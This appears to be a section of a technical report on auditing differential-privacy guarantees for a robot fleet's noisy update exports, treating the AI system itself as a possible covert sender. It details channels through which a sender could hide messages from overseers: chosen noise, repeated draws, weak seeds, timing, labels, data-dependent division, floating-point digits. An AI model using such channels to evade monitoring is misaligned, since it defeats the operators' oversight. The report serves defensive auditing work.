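Estimation becomes possible if the output probabilities change smoothly. Gorla and colleagues assume that the output lies in an interval of width W and that the slope of its probability density never exceeds some constant smaller than 2/W². For an interval of width 1 and a maximum slope of 1, the density must stay between 0.5 and 1.5 everywhere, so there is no very unlikely region of outputs where a rare event could go undetected.

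Their estimator divides the interval into bins and runs the program many times on each of two inputs. It then counts the outputs in each bin and reports the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two inputs' counts in the same bin. In tests with Laplace noise cut off at the ends of the interval, it reached the desired confidence with about 400 times fewer samples than the theorem requires.

The smoothness condition is strict. For Gaussian noise cut off at the ends of an interval of width 1, a standard deviation of 0.6 (epsilon 1.39) meets it, but 0.5 (epsilon 2) doesn't. The method is also designed for outputs that are single numbers, and extending it to a million coordinates would require bins in a million dimensions.

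Gorla and colleagues point out that a provider can lie about smoothness as well as about epsilon. If the estimate contradicts the claimed epsilon, the provider has lied about one or the other, but if it agrees, either the provider was honest or the outputs are not smooth and the estimate is wrong. Gorla and colleagues propose checking whether the counts in neighbouring bins differ by more than smoothness allows. In their experiments, this check worked unless the true slope was close to the claimed one.

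### False alarms and missed violations

Shi and Ma (2025), in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, distinguished the two mistakes an auditor can make: rejecting a program that keeps to its claimed trade-off curve (a false alarm) and accepting one that doesn't (a missed violation).

One test limits false alarms with no assumptions about the program. The auditor collects the same number of outputs from each of two inputs and sorts both lists. At every possible threshold, the auditor checks whether the shares of outputs above and below it stay within what the claimed curve allows, plus a margin for chance. With 10,000 outputs from each input and a 5% limit on false alarms, that margin is 2.6 percentage points.

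Shi and Ma prove that for any number of outputs and any auditor, the worst-case rate of missed violations is at least 1 minus the worst-case rate of false alarms. If an auditor limits false alarms to 5%, there is therefore some violation that the auditor will miss at least 95% of the time. Someone who ignored the data and rejected one program in twenty at random would do just as well in the worst case. The result holds for very large violations as well as borderline ones.

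Both rates can be small if the program has a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that as the output rises, the evidence for one input over the other never weakens. Gaussian noise with a fixed variance and Laplace noise with a fixed scale both have this property. A single threshold then gives the best test, and the rate of missed violations falls towards zero as the auditor collects more outputs.

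Even when the likelihood ratio is monotone, an audit can miss a leak that appears only in very rare outputs. Suppose a program outputs a random number between 0 and 1 for one input, and between 0 and 0.999999 for the other. An output in the last millionth of the range proves that the first input was used, but an auditor with 10,000 samples will almost never see one. Shi and Ma therefore exclude such extremes from their guarantee.

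### When the noise really is Gaussian

All these impossibility results rely on programs that few operators would write. An operator can fairly object that the fleet only clips each update, adds Gaussian noise and rounds. If that is true, σ determines how much can leak, and an audit can measure σ well.

Xiang and colleagues point out that, for Gaussian noise, finding a lower bound on epsilon amounts to finding an upper bound on the noise. They planted one canary per coordinate in simulated releases, and once they used the Gaussian trade-off curve, their one-run bounds came very close to the true values. Their order-statistics audit, described earlier, also starts from a known pair of output distributions. Gilbert and McMillan accept that testing may be feasible for a known and trusted program, for instance by estimating an average.

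The theorem showing how to turn a tester into an attack doesn't apply here, because its proof assumes a tester that accepts every program that treats two inputs alike, whatever its outputs look like. An auditor who is allowed to assume Gaussian noise can measure the size of the noise without comparing two inputs.

With this assumption, an audit can give an upper limit in bits. Suppose the auditor of the running example makes 6,000 guesses, half of them on updates with a canary, and 30.9% are wrong. The lower 95% confidence limit on the error rate is 29.9%. For Gaussian noise, that means mu is at most 1.06, so an update can carry at most 0.81 bits. Without the assumption, the same guesses show only that an update can carry at least 0.10 bits, and they give no upper limit.

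The reply is strong for planted updates, where the auditor tests the clipping and noise directly, but weaker for audits of training instead of the export step. When Xiang and colleagues planted gradients in real DP-SGD training on CIFAR-10, their bounds stayed below the theoretical values even with 10,000 canaries and the Gaussian curve.

The audit provides only one number, σ. Other conclusions, such as those about the shape of the noise in the tails, the behaviour of patterns that nobody planted, and the absence of rare failures, depend on the assumption that every exported file comes from the stated process. In that process, the software clips the whole update to length C, then adds fresh Gaussian noise that is independent of the sender and unknown to the receiver.

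The 6,000 guesses can't establish that assumption. If the software released a full file once in 11 million updates, there would be a 99.95% chance that none of the 6,000 audited updates was affected. In that case, the scores would look just as Gaussian, and the auditor would report the same 0.81 bits. Support for the assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as inspecting the code or controlling the device that adds the noise.

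## Checks that can support an upper bound

The capacity formula limits an update to 0.72/σ² bits only if four premises hold:

1. Every exported file has gone through the clip.
2. The noise is fresh, has the stated size, is independent of the sender and is unknown to the receiver.
3. The arithmetic and the file format reveal nothing beyond the noisy values.
4. The sender has no influence on the time, size or labels of an export.

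### Every export passes through the clip

The auditor starts by listing every way data can leave the site, including radios, removable drives, error reports and maintenance laptops. Only one route should be open, and it should lead through a separate export device that clips the updates, adds noise and rounds them. The auditor then tries to send an unprocessed file by each route. This takes a few days and shows that the listed routes are closed, but it can't reveal a route missing from the list.

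To test the clip, the auditor feeds the device known vectors on a test bench and subtracts the known noise from the result. The remainder should be no longer than C, apart from rounding. Some vectors should contain invalid entries such as NaN ("not a number"), the special value computers use for an undefined number. Any test of whether NaN is larger than something comes out false, so if the code clips only when the length exceeds C, a single NaN can let the whole update through unclipped. Cebere and colleagues found that of the privacy libraries they tested with NaN and infinite values, only Google's handled them correctly throughout. A safe device replaces any update that contains such a value with zeros.

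The computed length can also be slightly wrong. Adding up a million squares one after another in 32-bit arithmetic can understate the total by up to 6%, which would raise the ceiling at σ = 1 from 0.72 to 0.77 bits. Using 64-bit arithmetic makes this error negligible. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) describes understated sensitivity as a more basic fault than the known timing and floating-point problems.

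### Grey-box tests of the export code

A grey-box test looks inside the program but treats the noise generator as a sealed part. The method of Cebere and colleagues, applied to the export device, works as follows:

1. Run the code on one update and record every call to the noise generator, with its input, settings and output.
2. Run the code on a second update, but make each call return the recorded output.
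3. Compare everything that happens outside the noise generator and should not depend on the update. Any difference means that the code used the raw update where it shouldn't.
4. Compare the two inputs to the noise generator. If one of the updates is all zeros, they may differ by at most C.

Step 3 would catch the quantizer described earlier that writes a scale taken from the raw update into the file header, if the tester marks the scale as a value that must stay the same. If the noise generator is suspect, the tester can use a second version of the test, running the generator many times on the two recorded inputs and estimating its privacy loss statistically.

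| Library | Faults found |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Removes outliers, then calculates with the original data |
| SmartNoise SQL | Leaves a logarithm out of the privacy accounting, which makes it too cautious |
| Synthcity | Noise can be zero at one setting; a decision depends on private data |
| Diffprivlib | Calculates sensitivity from only one end of the permitted range; takes the list of classes from private data |
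| Private-PGM | Understates a sensitivity |
| MOSTLY AI | Counts the privacy cost of only one of two noisy results; decisions depend on private data |
| Opacus | Takes the expected batch size from the private number of examples |
| dpmm | Takes the range of values from private data |
| JAX-Privacy, Google Differential Privacy, PipelineDP, OpenDP | None |

The SmartNoise SDK fault is the one to look for in an export device, because the code cleaned the data but then used the uncleaned copy. The table can't be used to rank the libraries, because the researchers stopped testing each algorithm at its first fault. They reported the faults to the maintainers, who may have fixed them, so an auditor has to test the version the operator runs.

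The test needs little computing, but someone with access to the source code has to mark the calls that generate noise and the values that must stay constant. The faults it reports are almost always real, but a clean result covers only the inputs and code paths tested. Cebere and colleagues warn that the test may miss a failure that occurs in 0.01% of runs. The test must also save and restore the state of the random number generator. If the device draws its noise from a hardware source, the tester has to substitute a software generator and check separately that the deployed version differs from the tested one only in its noise source.

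### Noise that the sender can't choose

Anything that chooses the noise can choose noise that contains a message. Encrypted text looks like random numbers to anyone without the key, so this noise would pass every statistical test. The AI system whose messages the operator wants to limit therefore must not generate the noise, and neither may any software that it can modify.

Standard privacy practice doesn't require this separation. Near and Darais (2023) list four common threat models in the draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. All four treat the people who supply the data as trusted, because people have no incentive to violate their own privacy. Here the robot is the party under suspicion, even though a robot that adds its own noise appears to fit one of the four, the local model. According to the draft, a guarantee is meaningless if any of its trust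 assumptions fails.

The export device should draw the noise only after it has accepted the finished update, because a sender that saw the noise beforehand could adjust the update to it. The device should also draw the noise only once. A sender that can request 1,000 noisy versions and export the one it prefers gains up to log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits.

Even a separate device can have a weak random number generator. If a 32-bit seed determines all the noise, only about four billion noise vectors are possible, and an accomplice with an ordinary computer could try them all. A cryptographic generator with a seed of at least 128 bits from a physical source fixes this. Robots set up from copies of one disk image may also start with the same seed. Comparing every pair of the fleet's 1,000 daily files takes about 500,000 comparisons and reveals any shared noise, since independent noise vectors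 of a million coordinates have a correlation of only about 0.001. Comparing files cannot show that the noise is unpredictable, so the auditor also has to inspect the source of the seed and find out who has access to it.

The noise level is the easiest part to check, because measuring it takes only a single file. It should be a constant in the code. In Synthcity, it came from a formula that gave zero when two settings were equal, and the program then published the exact value.

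### Arithmetic and file format

Computers store most numbers in floating-point format, which has finer steps near zero than farther away. *Tiny bits matter*, an article by the privacy software company Tumult Labs, shows how this can reveal the input. If the input is 1.25, its sum with any noise value is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³. If the input is 0, the output is the noise itself, and small noise values can fall between those multiples. One such output rules out 1.25. With σ = 1 and a generator that uses every available digit, an input of 0 produces such an output about a quarter of the time.

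*Are We There Yet?* (2021) demonstrated an attack of this kind on several private algorithms, including models trained with DP-SGD. It also tested a common fix, drawing the noise from whole numbers. This removes the floating-point problem, but the time needed to draw a value depended on the value's size, so anyone who could measure that time could learn something about the noise.

Rounding to 8 bits after adding noise discards the revealing digits, but a tiny arithmetic error can still move a value across the border between two rounding steps. Suppose the 256 steps cover five standard deviations of noise on either side of zero. With 64-bit numbers and an equally accurate noise generator, such errors affect fewer than one update in 100 million. Even if each error exposed the whole file, they would add at most 0.08 bits per update. With 32-bit numbers, they affect about one coordinate in every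 update, so this argument fails and the operator needs 64-bit numbers or whole-number noise. With whole-number noise, the code must round the update before adding the noise and enforce the length limit on the rounded values.

### Timing, size and labels

In the robot-arm experiment of Duan and colleagues, each site returned a sample count, which is an example of an unprotected label. A sender that controls a 32-bit count can convey up to 32 bits. A sender that chooses the second at which a daily file leaves can convey up to 16.4 bits, because a day has 86,400 seconds. Both are far more than the 0.72 bits allowed in the update itself.

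The auditor should list everything the receiver can observe and count the values the sender could choose for each item. The operator can then remove these choices by sending one file of fixed length at a fixed time, with a serial number as its only label. A fixed release time also hides how long it took to draw the noise. If a robot has no update ready, the device should send zeros plus noise.

Error messages need the same treatment. Near and Darais describe a database query that divides by zero exactly when a certain person is in the data, so the error reveals that person's presence. The export device should keep its error log on site. These checks take little work beyond reviewing the network traffic, but they show only that the listed signals are fixed.

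### A proof that left out one step

A sound check of the code can still test it against a proof that doesn't apply to it. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found this problem with DP-SGD in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*. The usual privacy analysis covers the sum of the clipped gradients plus noise, but many implementations then divide the noisy sum by a batch size that depends on the private data.

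The division changes the noise. The operator described earlier protects single examples by adding noise with a standard deviation of 10c to the sum of 150 contributions, and claims a mu of 0.1. If the code divides the noisy sum by the number of examples, one additional example makes the noise 0.66% smaller. An update with a million coordinates reveals the size of the noise to within about 0.07%, so the cases with and without that example are 9.4 standard errors apart, and mu is in effect about 9.4.

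A sender could use this fault to transmit data. If the export code divides the noisy update by the number of demonstrations, and the sender can choose any number from 100 to 200, the receiver can infer that number from the size of the noise. The choice can carry almost 6.7 bits per update, more than nine times the ceiling.

Wang and colleagues audited one training step of four published methods, using datasets of four and five images. All four leaked more than their stated guarantees allowed. For three of the methods, the researchers chose a version of the Opacus library that matched the published description, so those results apply to the algorithm as described and not necessarily to the code its developers released. Auditing large datasets would have taken too much computation. For 60,000 images, they calculated that the provable guarantees of those three methods were noticeably weaker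 than claimed, while the fourth method's guarantee stayed close to its claim. When data are sampled at random, however, a weaker provable guarantee doesn't by itself show that a method leaks more.

Earlier audits missed the problem because they also tested the sum before the division. An auditor should therefore work from the exported bytes and check that the proof covers every step that produced them.

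The correction doesn't change the ceiling of 0.72/σ² if the code divides by a public constant, because the division only processes an output that already contains the noise. Wang and colleagues confirm that the old bound holds whenever the divisor is the same for both inputs.

### Formal verification and proof that the checked code ran

Formal verification uses a computer to prove a property of a program for every possible input. *Automatic Proofs of Differential Privacy*, Abuah's post on NIST's blog, presents formal verification tools as an alternative to testing and manual proofs. Cebere and colleagues note that these tools are little used because they require specialized programming languages that are hard to combine with existing software. Libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics offer a compromise by letting developers build programs from vetted parts while the library tracks sensitivity.

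An export device is a good candidate for full verification because its program is short. The useful properties to prove are that no vector longer than C reaches the noise step and that only the noisy vector reaches the output. Proving them takes specialist work, which the developers have to repeat when the code changes. The proof doesn't cover the compiler, the chip or the source of randomness unless the verifiers include them.

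The auditor also needs evidence that the verified program produced the files that left the site. There are several ways to get it:

- **Recomputation.** The export device keeps each raw update and noise seed in a sealed log. An auditor on site reruns the program and compares the result with the exported file, bit for bit. At 4 bytes per parameter, the log of a 1,000-robot fleet grows by 4 gigabytes a day. A match shows that the file contains no message disguised as noise, provided that the seed came from a trusted source. The log must never leave the site, because the seeds would let a receiver subtract the noise from every past file.
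- **Hardware attestation.** A secure processor signs a statement that identifies the program it is running, and the auditor compares this with the checked code. Nobody has to store raw updates, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer. Near and Darais note that attacks could extract sensitive data from several such processors. In this case, extracting the noise seed would be enough to defeat the bound.
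- **Cryptographic proof.** With a zero-knowledge proof, the device can show that it clipped the update and added noise as described, without revealing either. Cebere and colleagues point out that such a proof establishes only that the program followed its description, so it would not have exposed the missing step in DP-SGD. Proving a calculation on a million coordinates also takes far more computing than doing it.

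The proof or signature can itself hide data, because it may contain random-looking numbers that its creator chose. An on-site checker should verify it and then delete it before the update leaves.

### Ceilings from file length and simulation

The simplest upper bound is the length of the file, which is 8 million bits in the running example. It holds regardless of the clip and the noise, provided that the file has a fixed length and nothing else gets out. This bound takes almost no work to check, but it is 11 million times the ceiling at σ = 1.

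The operator can reduce the number of clean updates needed by sending less data in each one. Suppose each file contains only 10,000 of the million coordinates, chosen using a public list that the sender has no influence over. The file is then 80,000 bits long, and a complete failure of the noise exposes a hundredth as much. Keeping the average exposure from rare failures below 0.72 bits takes 330,000 clean updates instead of 33 million. A fleet of 1,000 robots exports that many in 11 months, although the model learns from fewer coordinates at a time.

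Simulation can give much lower figures, but under an assumption that a deliberate sender can break. PAC privacy, which Xiao and Devadas introduced in 2023, starts from a stated distribution of inputs. The analyst draws many inputs from it, runs the program on each and measures how much the outputs vary before adding Gaussian noise. For noise of equal size in every coordinate, this gives

bits per update ≤ 0.72 × v/(σ²C²),

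where v is the average squared distance between a clipped update and the mean of all clipped updates. If honest robots produce updates that typically lie 0.1C from their mean, v is 0.01C², and the limit at σ = 1 is 0.0072 bits.

This is a valid limit on what the updates reveal about ordinary training data if the distribution is realistic and there are enough simulations to estimate v reliably. But a sender hiding a message chooses its own distribution. It can give every update the maximum length the clip allows, which brings the limit back to 0.72 bits. A simulation of honest behaviour therefore can't support a claim about covert capacity.

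### What the NIST guidelines say about audits

The 2023 draft of NIST's guidelines leaves the rules for auditing to a future standard. Near and Darais write that this standard should describe how to evaluate systems by auditing the implementation and measuring the privacy it provides. They want certification to cover every hazard in the document, including the unit of privacy, side channels and data security. A canary test addresses only some of these hazards, so the draft doesn't support calling a passed test a certification. NIST published the final version in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues), and an audit report should refer to that version.

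Near and Darais also warn of "privacy theater", measures that claim to protect privacy but don't. A precise audit statement makes this harder. In *Pre-registered empirical privacy for DP model releases*, jdreben argues that an epsilon is a privacy claim only if it is stated with the privacy unit, the neighbouring relation, the accounting method and the part of training that the epsilon covers. The proposal also asks publishers to commit to a test protocol before seeing the results.

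### A model audit statement

The statement below is for the running example, with invented but consistent results.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | An update carries at most ten hidden bits on average, whatever code the sender uses. |
| Privacy unit | One whole update, compared with an update of zeros |
| System | 1,000 robots, each exporting 1 million 8-bit parameters a day; σ = 1; a cryptographic hash identifies the export code |
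| Receiver's access | Every exported file, but no seeds, logs or error messages |
| Canaries | Single-coordinate and spread patterns of length 10C, planted before the clip in about half of 6,000 exports; hidden coin flips decided which |
| Protocol | The auditor fixed the patterns, threshold and number of guesses beforehand. |
| Measured floor | 30.9% of guesses were wrong, so an update can carry at least 0.10 bits (95% confidence). |
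| Ceiling in normal operation | 0.81 bits, if the noise is Gaussian and the other premises hold (95% confidence) |
| Allowance for rare failures | 2.7 million bench exports matched their recomputed files, so failures add at most 8.9 bits (95% confidence). |
| Total | 9.7 bits per update, or 9,700 a day for the fleet (at least 90% confidence, given the premises) |
| Checked by the auditor | Export routes, clip, arithmetic, file format, timing and labels |
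| Checked by an outside laboratory | Noise generator and source of its seeds |
| Not checked | Whether the manufacturer altered the chips after the laboratory chose its samples |
| Reasons for a new audit | Any change to the code, compiler, chip, file format or export schedule; an opened device; a file that doesn't match its recomputation; repeated noise; a newly found error in the proof |

The allowance for failures assumes that bench runs fail independently and at the same rate as exports in service. At 100 files a second, the bench runs take about eight hours. The result applies only to the version of the code identified by the hash. D'Silva and colleagues similarly limit their refutation to "the audited implementation".

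The operator could justifiably write in its public summary, "If the deployed devices behave like the tested ones and the receiver can't learn the noise, an update can carry at most 9.7 hidden bits on average, with at least 90% confidence."

"An independent audit confirmed that no more than 0.10 bits can leave in an update" would be an overclaim. It presents the measured lower bound as an upper bound and omits the assumptions on which any upper bound depends.
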